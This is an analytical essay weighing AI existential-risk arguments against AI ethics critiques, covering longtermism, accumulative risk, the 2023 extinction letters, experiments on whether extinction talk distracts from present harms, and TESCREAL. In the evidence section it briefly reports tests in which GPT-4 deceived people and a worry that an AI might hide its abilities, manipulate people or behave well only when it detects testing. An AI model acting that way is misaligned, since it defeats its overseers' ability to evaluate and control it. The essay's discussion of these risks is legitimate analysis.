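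The argument also depends on valuing future lives as much as present ones. If we discounted the value of lives by even 1% a year, a life 1,000 years from now would count about a 20,000th as much as one today, and the argument would fail. Greaves and MacAskill say moral philosophers almost unanimously reject such discounting, and a person's date of birth does seem a poor reason to care less about their pain.

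A less obvious weakness in longtermists' estimates of the number of future people is that they depend on the risk of extinction in later centuries. Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that people have overestimated the value of reducing such risks, and begins with cumulative risk, the danger added up over time. Suppose humanity faces a 20% chance of extinction every century. If it survives this century, it can expect only about four more. At 10 billion lives a century, that is 40 billion future people instead of 100 trillion, and a one-in-a-million cut in the risk is worth 40,000 of their lives. To keep the larger estimate, a longtermist who thinks the danger is high now has to expect it to become very low later. That could happen if superintelligence is a danger humanity has to survive only once, but the estimate then depends on another guess.

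### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Suppose you can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (a billion billion). The gamble has 1,000 times the expected value, but if you take it, the 1,000 will almost certainly die and no one will be saved. Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to accept such gambles however small the chance becomes. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

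They reply that rejecting fanaticism also leads to strange results. Suppose someone starts with the certain rescue and repeatedly accepts a chance 1% smaller in exchange for a vastly greater benefit. Each trade looks good, but after about 2,750 of them the chance is one in a trillion. To avoid that outcome, they have to refuse one of the trades because the chance is 1% smaller, however much greater the benefit. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants a consistent theory, though it doesn't show that the gamble is wise.

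Greaves and MacAskill also argue that society's choice isn't fanatical. They guess that spending $1 billion would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by one in 100,000, and people sensibly wear cycle helmets to reduce a one-in-a-million risk of death. But a $10,000 donation would reduce the AI risk by only one in ten billion, and they accept that few everyday decisions depend on such small chances. The helmet comparison is also limited because the AI figure, unlike the cyclist's risk, doesn't come from accident records.

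In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God. They note that if the possible loss is infinite, any probability above zero would outweigh everything else. The comparison fits a one-in-a-trillion gamble well, but not the view of someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 5%. Richards and colleagues consider extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely", so they disagree with that person mainly about the probability, not how to reason with it.

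They also point out that society spends little on preventing asteroid strikes because other problems are more pressing. Greaves and MacAskill use asteroids to argue the opposite. By 2012 a NASA survey had tracked more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, for $71 million. That small budget was well spent, even though a strike was unlikely, and nobody had to make asteroids a global priority. Expected value is most useful for deciding where the next million dollars should go. Greaves and MacAskill aren't sure their conclusion would hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the far future.

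### Known victims and justice

Many people think they owe more to a particular person in danger than to a large group who each face a tiny risk. If the 1,000 people in the example are children whom criminals are already blackmailing, abandoning them to reduce everyone's risk by one in a million seems deeply wrong. Some philosophers hold that no number of tiny benefits to different people can outweigh a grave harm to one person.

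Greaves and MacAskill answer this objection with cases such as a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. One soldier made little difference to any other person's prospects, but many would say he had a duty to fight. They concede in a footnote that their examples don't involve giving up a chance to save many identified people. The objection is therefore strong when the victims are known, but much weaker when the 1,000 victims are a statistical forecast, as in most prevention programmes, because each potential victim then also faces only a small risk.

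Ranking harms by their total can also conflict with justice. If a company can prevent either 1,000 injuries among strangers or 900 among people its own product is hurting, a simple count favours the strangers, but many people would say the company owes more to those it harms. Adding up harms and benefits can also justify placing the harm on the same poor neighbourhood every time, if everyone else gains enough.

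But concern for justice doesn't always put present harms first. If a few companies are seriously risking everybody's lives, they are doing so without the consent of billions of people, including many who will never use their products. Someone who cares about power and consent has reason to object to that even if they give no weight to future people. The same concern applies to those who study the risk. *Democratising Risk* argues that their field must meet high standards because it could affect many people's lives.

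### A high risk matters without longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill cite a 2018 survey in which 352 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for existential risk from human-level AI. If there were a 5% chance that AI would kill everyone alive today, the expected loss would be 400 million deaths. Greaves and MacAskill suppose that spending $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk. The money would then save 4 million lives in expectation, at a cost of $250 each, compared with $4,000 per life saved by bed nets.

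With their cautious estimate of 0.1%, the same money would save 80,000 expected lives at $12,500 each, and bed nets would be the better choice. People who put the risk at several per cent can therefore justify spending more on it without longtermism, provided their estimate is roughly right and the billion dollars would reduce the risk.

*A case against strong longtermism* recommends basing support for reducing existential risk on a variety of values rather than on speculation about the size of the future. A longtermist and a parent worried about children already born could then back the same safety test.

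### When smaller harms add up

Existential-risk researchers usually imagine catastrophe as one overwhelming event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this a decisive risk. She contrasts it with an accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares the process to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

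Her main example is a catastrophe in 2040 that no single AI system planned. By then, AI-made propaganda and fake videos have destroyed people's trust in their governments and one another, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and without trust people can't organise a recovery. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

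If Kasirzadeh is right, some work on present harms also reduces existential risk. She wants many bodies to monitor different sectors and share warnings, alongside central control of the most advanced AI. People who study existential risk had written about accumulating harms before her, and some have since taken up the idea. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) notes that in 2002 Bostrom described a slow erosion of humanity's core values. The survey *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats mass unemployment, concentrated power and the erosion of shared knowledge as accumulative risks.

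The weakest step in the accumulative hypothesis is from serious damage to permanent collapse. Past civilisations have fallen without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19. The pandemic did show how quickly a crisis can spread, but societies also developed vaccines and recovered. For the hypothesis to hold, damage has to build up faster than people repair it, and Kasirzadeh leaves the point of no return for later research. She calls for computer simulations to support the hypothesis, and argues that there is no inherent reason to find it less plausible than the decisive one, which may be true but isn't evidence that either will happen.

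Even the early steps are hard to observe. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a user who keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each sympathetic reply could pass a safety test while the user gradually stops considering other explanations. If he becomes isolated, the chatbot may have caused it, or he may have turned to the chatbot because he was already lonely. The paper presents this as a hypothesis to study. Chatbots could also make many people lonelier without making civilisation more likely to collapse.

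A related argument is that existential risk from AI depends on human failings such as recklessness, so society can concentrate on those failings and largely ignore superintelligence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets it out step by step. The conclusion doesn't follow, because one of the failings might be giving a powerful system the wrong goals, and fixing that could take the specialised research that is supposedly unnecessary.

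The accumulative view could also support only some of accountability researchers' priorities. Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social harm has existential implications, so a funder who ranked present harms by their contribution to collapse might pay to protect power grids and ignore a biased hiring tool. Accountability researchers would say that a woman rejected by the tool has a valid complaint even if civilisation is secure.

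### What counts as evidence

Trust and safety teams set priorities mostly from evidence of what happens on their services. Stamos lists user reports, random samples, surveys and prosecution statistics as sources. Each is incomplete, since victims may not report abuse and police may not prosecute it. Teams can also count their activity more easily than its benefit. Stamos contrasts about 900 Community Notes that appeared in the United States over six months with about 35 million labels from professional fact-checkers in the EU. These figures show a large gap in coverage, but not how many labels were accurate or changed anyone's mind.

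Accountability researchers prefer documented cases and audits that others can repeat. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reports that Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention to go to known problems, such as biased outputs and lost privacy, rather than speculative ones. This standard guards against inventing dangers, but under it a harm usually counts only after someone has suffered it, or at least after the faulty system exists.

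However, some present harms don't meet that standard. In one study that Li and colleagues cite, social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some teenagers, worse for others and no clear change for the rest. Longer studies would be needed to show whether months of chatbot conversations harm people, and which people.

Existential-risk researchers also accept forecasts, surveys of experts, theoretical arguments and experiments on models, because there are no past human extinctions to study. But as Kasirzadeh notes, data about unprecedented risks are scarce and may be unreliable. Forecasts can also change quickly. Häggström says the most respected analysis from 2020 put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away, while by 2024 many estimates were below ten years. Forecasters should revise their estimates when AI improves faster than expected, but such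 a large revision in four years is a reason to distrust precise dates.

Experiments can test parts of the argument before any disaster. Häggström cites early tests in which OpenAI's GPT-4 showed signs of being able to deceive people, one of them involving insider trading, and calls the results isolated and relatively harmless. They are evidence that a model can deceive people under certain conditions, but predicting a takeover requires further claims about the goals and abilities of later models.

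Richards and colleagues would wait for clearer signs. They argue that an AI would need people until mining, power stations, chip factories and shipping were all automated, and that each major step would give people a chance to intervene. Häggström worries that a capable AI might hide its abilities or aims until it was strong enough to win, and adds that it could manipulate people instead of waiting for robots. Automated mines and chip factories would be hard to hide, so they are useful to watch. A model's good behaviour in a test is much less reassuring if the model can tell that it is being tested.

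## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

According to the distraction argument, focusing on existential risk takes attention, money or political effort away from harms that AI already causes, such as those from biased software. If so, someone who thinks extinction very unlikely has a reason to oppose those who warn about it rather than ignore them. The dispute is older than ChatGPT, but it became prominent in spring 2023.

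### The letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute is a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The letter's early signatories included Elon Musk and the prize-winning AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and it eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures. It asked whether people should let machines flood the world with propaganda, take over every job, or become minds that might replace us. Its evidence that AI could be dangerous included the "Stochastic Parrots" paper that had led to Timnit Gebru's departure from Google.

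The researchers who wrote the paper did not welcome the citation. Margaret Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's priorities suited the institute's supporters, and called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". On 31 March, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter steered discussion towards imagined risks and addressed none of the ongoing harms. The harms they named were worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for their products' outputs.

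"None" was an exaggeration. The letter mentioned propaganda, and it proposed legal liability for harm caused by AI and ways to tell real media from synthetic. The reply endorsed the last proposal. But the letter did not mention the people who label data or the artists whose work companies had used, so the complaint about its priorities had some basis.

The Future of Life Institute answered the same day in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), saying that discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers were also "deeply concerning" and that nobody had to choose between the two sets of problems.

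In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known AI researchers, left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, responded that experts had warned about AI's present risks for years, and that people should concentrate on those instead of "sci-fi".

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) followed on 30 May. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other large-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement named no harm that AI was already causing, but the release added that the world must also address such harms. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the centre, said that while people grapple with immediate risks such as misinformation, governments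 and the industry must also confront the threat to human existence. About a week later, the centre's *AI Safety Newsletter* backed two proposals from the AI Now Institute, one to make developers legally liable for harm and the other to let people override an AI's decisions.

*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a Nature editorial published in June, argued that doomsday talk does harm by encouraging countries to race to build an all-powerful machine, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It also argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. *Big bang, low bar*, a later article that answers the editorial, also cites a Washington Post piece published the week after the editorial, in which critics said that people worried about extinction obsessed over one kind of catastrophe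 "to the exclusion of many others".

Price and Connelly replied in *Nature and the Machines* (July 2023) that Nature had joined the critics who wanted to push aside the question of whether AI poses an existential risk. Brauner and Chan argued in a TIME article, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), that a person could take that risk seriously and still discuss present harms.

### Four versions of the argument

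These articles make several claims at once, and each claim needs different evidence.

| What extinction talk supposedly takes | What would support the claim | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public attention | People or news outlets care less about present harms after hearing about extinction | Concern about present harms holds steady or rises |
| Research money and researchers | Funders or scientists drop work on present harms for work on extinction | The money comes from donors who would never have paid for research on bias |
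| Legislators' time | Legislatures delay or abandon bills on present harms to deal with extinction | Such bills progress as fast as they otherwise would have |
| Pressure on companies | Companies use distant risks to delay or weaken duties that would apply now | Warnings about distant risks bring companies stricter duties now |

In 2023, Richards and colleagues gave the clearest account of how the first three could happen. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can't study everything, and funders have to choose. People also copy one another in what they worry about, so a whole society's attention can settle on one subject. Richards and colleagues accepted that discussing a rogue superintelligence could usefully draw policymakers' attention to AI safety, but feared that it might backfire because the subject is so emotive.

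Any version of the argument is hard to test because talk of extinction grew alongside interest in AI generally. Suppose newspapers ran 100 stories a month about biased algorithms before ChatGPT and 300 a month afterwards. If they would have run 400 without the talk of extinction, that talk displaced 100 stories a month even though coverage tripled. Growth in attention to present harms is therefore not enough to refute the argument.

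Showing that some effort has moved doesn't prove the argument either, because "distraction" implies that the new subject deserves that effort less. Moving some money from bias research to preventing extinction could be sensible if there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone, but even a small transfer is a waste if the chance is negligible. People who agree on where the money went can therefore still disagree about whether it was a distraction, because they disagree about the risk.

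### Three experiments with 10,800 people

The best direct evidence concerns public attention. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

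Participants in each experiment saw either one of three sets of five headlines with short opening texts, or no headlines. One set covered existential threats, another immediate dangers and the third AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results.

Participants then rated the "capability" of AI for various outcomes, meaning how likely they thought AI was to cause each one or be capable of causing it. In the second experiment, they also rated "likelihood", the chance that the outcome would happen within ten years, and "impact", how significant it would be if it did. Hoes and Gilardi added these two ratings because they realised that "capability" might mix them together.

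As expected, the existential headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms, which should fall if the distraction argument is right.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
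| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its P-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so they could expect three or four "significant" results by chance alone, and they adjusted the P-values to allow for this.

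Six of the seven changes are rises, including the only clearly significant one. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact, which barely missed significance after the adjustment. A plausible explanation is that a biased hiring tool may seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But the third experiment did not reproduce the fall. Its unadjusted P-value of 0.45 implies a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely among Americans. The experiment included no Britons, so it can't show whether the headlines had that effect on them.

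The experiments also showed that people were already more worried about present harms. In the third experiment, whichever headlines participants had seen, they rated present harms well above existential ones for both capability and likelihood, and about equal for impact.

The study found no consistent evidence that existential-risk narratives distract from present harms, which is a weaker claim than the "do not distract" in its title. Participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, so the experiments can't show what years of such news might do. By 2024 people in the control group had also lived through a year of public argument about extinction, which may have reduced the effect of five more headlines. The ratings also can't show whether extinction displaces bias from the limited space on a newspaper's front page, because participants could give both eight out of ten.

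A much smaller survey experiment, with 82 respondents, found that asking people about AI safety may increase their support for policies against AI bias. Those who answered questions about safety first supported such policies more than those who had not yet considered safety, by 0.23 on a standardised scale. Asking about either subject first did not reduce concern about the other, and people who worried more about safety also tended to worry more about bias.

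The survey was a project for a course on AI safety, and one positive result from it is weak evidence. It compared three attitudes (a problem's perceived importance, support for policy and support for research funding) in both directions, which makes six comparisons. If the six were independent and there were no real effects, the chance that at least one would look significant would still be about one in four. The experiment is worth repeating with more people, but this survey is no reason to believe that talk of extinction helps the campaign against bias.

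### Searches, followers and the news

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* concludes that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. It relies partly on a late 2023 analysis of five kinds of evidence: laws, internet searches, social media followers, grants and the history of environmentalism. Both works involve people with some commitment to the existential-risk side. One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, and the earlier analyst worked in AI governance and acknowledged being closer to that side. The analyst also admitted that each kind of evidence was weak by itself.

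Google searches for AI ethics researchers and organisations mostly held steady or rose after the extinction coverage of spring 2023. A statistical model meant to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of interest in AI generally suggested that more searches about existential risk led to moderately more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and moderately fewer for copyright. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The estimated effect on searches for "AI ethics" was slightly negative, although those searches rose over the period.

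The model's result depends on the assumption that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which the analyst conceded was false. A lawsuit against an AI company, for example, could make people look up both its safety record and its critics. Searches for copyright are also a poor measure of interest in AI's harms, because people look it up for many other reasons.

Well-known critics, including Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, gained Twitter followers faster during and after that spring. This counts against the idea that the extinction debate silenced them. But they may have gained followers because of that debate, since reporters covering a dispute need someone to speak for each side. That would not necessarily bring more attention to present harms, such as the arrest of a man because of a faulty face match.

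Both counts stop in 2023, but later studies of the news suggest the same. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that news articles focused more than research papers on tangible effects on society, such as misuse, misinformation, and economic and environmental harm. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) cites research by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, that found growing coverage of AI incidents involving synthetic media, child safety, fraud and jobs. If talk of extinction had displaced present harms from the news, coverage of these incidents would probably have shrunk. Coverage could still have grown less than it would have without talk of extinction.

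The environmental comparison is about whether fear of climate change distracted people from local problems such as air pollution. Rich countries reduced much of their air pollution before they took climate change seriously, and poorer countries never stopped caring about theirs. The analyst rightly gave this little weight. Burning less coal reduces both air pollution and climate change, whereas testing whether a model can help build a weapon does nothing for someone refused a loan because of a biased tool.

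### Research money and researchers

There is much less evidence on funding. The Ford Foundation made new grants to the Algorithmic Justice League and DAIR in August 2023, after the extinction statement, so these organisations had not lost an important supporter. But foundations plan grants months ahead, and nobody knows whether the grants would have been larger if there had been less talk of extinction.

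Whether existential-risk research takes money from work on present harms depends mostly on where that money would otherwise have gone. A donor who funds it because of expected-value calculations might have chosen malaria nets or pandemic prevention instead, in which case the money came from global health rather than from audits of hiring software. But when a university or government has a fixed budget for "AI safety", every grant for one kind of work leaves less for the other. To test whether extinction research displaces work on present harms in this way, researchers would need to follow particular funders over time and ask what they turned down.

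Researchers' time may be harder to share than money. Bristow and colleagues report a complaint from AI ethicists that the existential-risk community is better at recruiting college students, and note that some in that community dispute that resources are unequal. A doctoral student who spends five years on controlling superintelligence can't spend those years auditing welfare software, but might otherwise have worked at a bank. Surveys of people choosing careers could show how often existential-risk research draws them from work on present harms and how often from unrelated jobs.

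### Legislators' time

This version of the argument has an obvious mechanism, because a legislature can debate only so many bills. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, including cyberattacks, disinformation and child sexual exploitation material. The committee did not rule out a catastrophe.

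Judging by the laws they later made, governments don't seem to have forgotten present harms. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. The British government's AI summit that autumn concentrated on extreme risks, but it produced no law. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Since then, Congress has passed the Take It Down Act, and California has passed two laws to protect children from chatbots.

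*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader count. It covers 684 federal documents about AI, including both proposals and enacted laws, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 2026. A document could count towards several risks, but it counted as treating a risk in detail only if it described specific measures, usually in at least a paragraph.

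| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that treat it in detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak security of AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Failure of governance | 267 | 107 |
| AI that lacks capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |
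| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits | 21 | 1 |

More than twice as many documents mention discrimination as mention AI pursuing its own goals, the classic fear of existential-risk researchers. A supporter of the distraction argument could reply that dangerous capabilities and weapons are also part of the existential-risk agenda, and each appears more often than discrimination. They could add that environmental harm and concentrated power, which now take up much of the accountability groups' time, get almost no detailed treatment.

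But the most common subjects are security, failures of governance and whether AI works reliably, which belong to neither community alone. Officials have long had rules for security and privacy, and Hung and colleagues suggest that risks fitting existing categories are easier to write about. They also think legislators may avoid subjects such as inequality because they are hard to agree on. Either reason could explain the neglect of concentrated power, even if talk of extinction played no part.

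The count gives a single total for six years, so it can't show whether attention to discrimination changed after spring 2023. It also counts a minor proposal the same as a major law. A language model sorted the documents, and MIT, which ran the underlying project, warns that the model sometimes marked documents as covering a risk when they only used the language of governance. A better test would track hearings and bills month by month, and compare legislators who took up extinction with similar colleagues who did not.

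Some rules could also conflict directly. Richards and colleagues point out that limits on publishing AI models, meant to stop dangerous systems from spreading, could make AI less transparent and help a few companies keep a monopoly. That would harm the accountability groups' cause even if legislators had unlimited time.

The opposite also happens. In March 2026 Florida's governor told state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute, the group that had asked for the pause, on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. Here the institute was helping a government with a present harm, though one example can't show how often this happens.

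### Whether companies use distant risks to avoid present duties

The most serious accusation is that companies benefit from the fear of extinction. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna of DAIR and Emily Bender say that companies publish poor research that will "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". The present harms they cite include wrongful arrests, wage theft and deepfake pornography. They also call the voluntary promises that AI companies made to Biden in 2023 toothless. Bender still held this view in May 2026. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her telling the BBC that companies say "look over here" while they damage the environment and exploit workers.

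Suppose a legislature is considering one bill that would make companies test their hiring tools for bias this year, and another that would require safety tests only for models far more capable than any that exist. A company that praised the second bill while lobbying against the first would look responsible without yet paying for any tests.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* replies that companies usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco and energy companies did. Frightening people is also a risky way to avoid regulation, since frightened voters may demand more of it. The paper adds that companies do respond to present harms, citing Google's decision to take an image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. This last point is weak because the pictures embarrassed Google in front of its customers, whereas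 poor conditions for the workers who label its data are much easier to overlook.

Companies can also resist rules about present harms without talking about extinction. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed AB 1064, a California bill on companion chatbots that was vetoed. The objections reported at the time were about the loss of AI tutors and a possible ban, not superintelligence.

The distraction argument can also be useful to a company. Meta's leaders did not sign the extinction statement, and Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and that he doubted speculative predictions about AI. He may have believed this, but the view also suits a company that would rather not have limits on its future models.

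Guessing at executives' motives can't settle the accusation, because a warning's effect on the rules for present harms need not depend on whether it was sincere. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the influence of such narratives on institutions' agendas, funding and regulation as an open question that the survey experiments don't answer. To test the accusation as it applies to companies, researchers could compare what each company tells legislators about distant risks with its position on every bill that would cost it money now. The lawsuits against OpenAI may provide better evidence, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents that could show whether anyone at the company planned to use talk of extinction to avoid the subject of present harms.

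## Disputes over hype, ideology and what AI can do

Critics accuse the existential-risk community of distracting people. Some also say its warnings advertise AI, others trace its ideas to eugenics, and many doubt that AI will ever be powerful enough to threaten humanity. Existential-risk researchers complain in turn that AI ethicists underrate the technology and propose remedies nobody can build.

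### Whether warnings of extinction advertise AI

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who attack the industry's claims in their book *The AI Con*, consider fear of extinction "another kind of AI hype". In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, an interview from autumn 2025, Bender said that anyone who claims a system could kill everyone is also claiming that it is very powerful. "Boosters" expect AI to solve every problem and "doomers" expect it to end the world, but both tell the public that such AI is imminent and inevitable. Hanna added that the two groups often move in the same circles, and that many people trying to make AI safe work inside the industry.

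Their book begins with a US Senate forum in late 2023, where Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, asked participants for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. Hanna calls this the wrong question when people are already using AI to make fake pornography and choose targets in war.

Grand claims about AI help to raise money. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, points to SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in June 2026. Much of its pitch depended on the claim that the industry would soon create artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match or surpass people at almost any mental task. But SpaceX was promising enormous benefits. Supporting Bender and Hanna's charge would require evidence that the prospect of extinction attracts investors too.

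*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* found no evidence that warnings about existential risk attract investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but it seems more likely that ChatGPT's success caused both the investment and the fear. Still, a lack of evidence doesn't show that warnings have no effect on investors.

A warning can be good advertising and still be true. A drug company that says its new sedative is dangerously strong is also telling customers that it works, but they should still read the label. The charge of hype is a reason to distrust a company's word and look for other evidence.

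The charge of hype applies best to executives who both warn about AI and build it. A chief executive who says that AI could kill everyone, and that a careful company should therefore build it first, is making a case for investing in his company. In September 2026 Anthropic said it supported "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development", and two months later it released a new model. A company can sincerely want a limit that binds everyone while refusing to stop alone, but it is hard for outsiders to check whether it is sincere.

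The charge is much weaker against people with no stake in an AI company, such as many of the academics, politicians and campaigners who signed the 2023 extinction statement. The pause in training the largest models that the Future of Life Institute asked for would not help a company sell them, and neither would the worldwide halt that Eliezer Yudkowsky wants.

Bender and Hanna have another reason to doubt the warnings. In a passage that Eye magazine quotes, they write that people worried about humanity's future should be trying to "build political will to decarbonise", but that there is instead a rush towards larger models that use more energy. This is a fair complaint about a company that trains such models, but it makes little sense against people who want a halt, which would also stop the growth in energy use from training.

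### TESCREAL and the charge of eugenics

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, introduced the acronym TESCREAL in 2023. It stands for seven overlapping sets of beliefs that they say drive the race to build AGI:

- **Transhumanism** is the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves radically.
- **Extropianism** was the first organised transhumanist movement, and flourished in the early 1990s.
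- **Singularitarianism** emphasises the "singularity", often understood as the point at which AI begins to improve itself and quickly far surpasses people.
- **Cosmism**, in its modern form, looks forward to colonising space and re-engineering the universe.
- **Rationalism** here means a community that tries to reason better, not the older school of philosophy.
- **Effective altruism** and **longtermism** complete the list.

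DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises Gebru and Torres's argument that the goal of building AGI has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that racism, ableism and other eugenicist attitudes remain widespread among those pursuing it. Gebru and Torres also say that these people use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

Torres traced transhumanism back to eugenics in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a conversation with Gebru. The first eugenicists wanted to change the population over generations by getting people with supposedly desirable traits to have more children and other people to have fewer. Early transhumanists wanted to go beyond perfecting humanity and imagined a superior species that would come after it. From the 1970s, genetic engineering offered a way to alter individuals directly, and the modern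 transhumanist movement formed around such technologies in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

Gebru found the connection to AI in a 2007 book on AGI by the cosmist Ben Goertzel and a collaborator. She says Goertzel wanted AGI in order to create beings that were no longer human. Nick Bostrom is the link to existential risk. According to Torres, Bostrom took part in the extropian movement, helped to found longtermism, and defined existential risk in transhumanist terms in his first paper on the subject.

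The early part of this history is sound. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, openly supported eugenics, and Bostrom's career shows that transhumanist ideas influenced the study of existential risk. The case is weaker for the other movements. Many effective altruists want to help the poorest people alive today and have no interest in creating a new species. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist website LessWrong, says he has never met a cosmist. Torres also cites leading longtermists who wrote approvingly of Charles Murray, known for his claims about race and IQ. These examples are evidence about those writers, but showing that their attitudes are "widespread" would require something like a survey.

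Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports that critics find the TESCREAL label too broad or too slanted to be useful. Torres replies that TESCREAL is a "secular religion" with room for a "clash of eschatologies", or rival beliefs about how the world will end. But the label then covers both people who want to build AGI as fast as possible and people who want to ban it, so it reveals little about which laws a "TESCREAList" would support. Häggström instead argues that the conflict between AI ethics and AI safety rests mostly on misunderstandings, and that the two should join forces against the accelerationists.

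### Whether origins matter to the risk

*Against TESCREALISM* accuses Torres of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging an idea by where it came from. A belief can have a disreputable history and still be true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", pioneered the study of correlation, and Ronald Fisher, another eugenicist, popularised the significance tests that researchers use today. Their support for eugenics is no reason to reject an audit of racial bias that uses these methods.

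The usual argument that AI might kill everyone doesn't depend on any view about who should have children. A person can find transhumanism repellent and still believe that people may lose control of a very capable system. Bristow and colleagues report that researchers both inside and outside the existential-risk community reply that preventing such a catastrophe is worthwhile, whatever else the early advocates of prevention believed.

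The origins matter more when deciding what counts as a catastrophe. Existential risk includes the loss of future prospects as well as extinction. If those prospects include trillions of digital minds spread across the galaxy, a healthy human civilisation that chose to stay on Earth might count as a disaster. That judgement depends on the values Torres criticises, but people don't need to hold those values to think it would be bad if everyone died.

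They also matter when people have to rely on a community's judgement, as they do for the chance of an AI catastrophe, because the people estimating it may share a blind spot.

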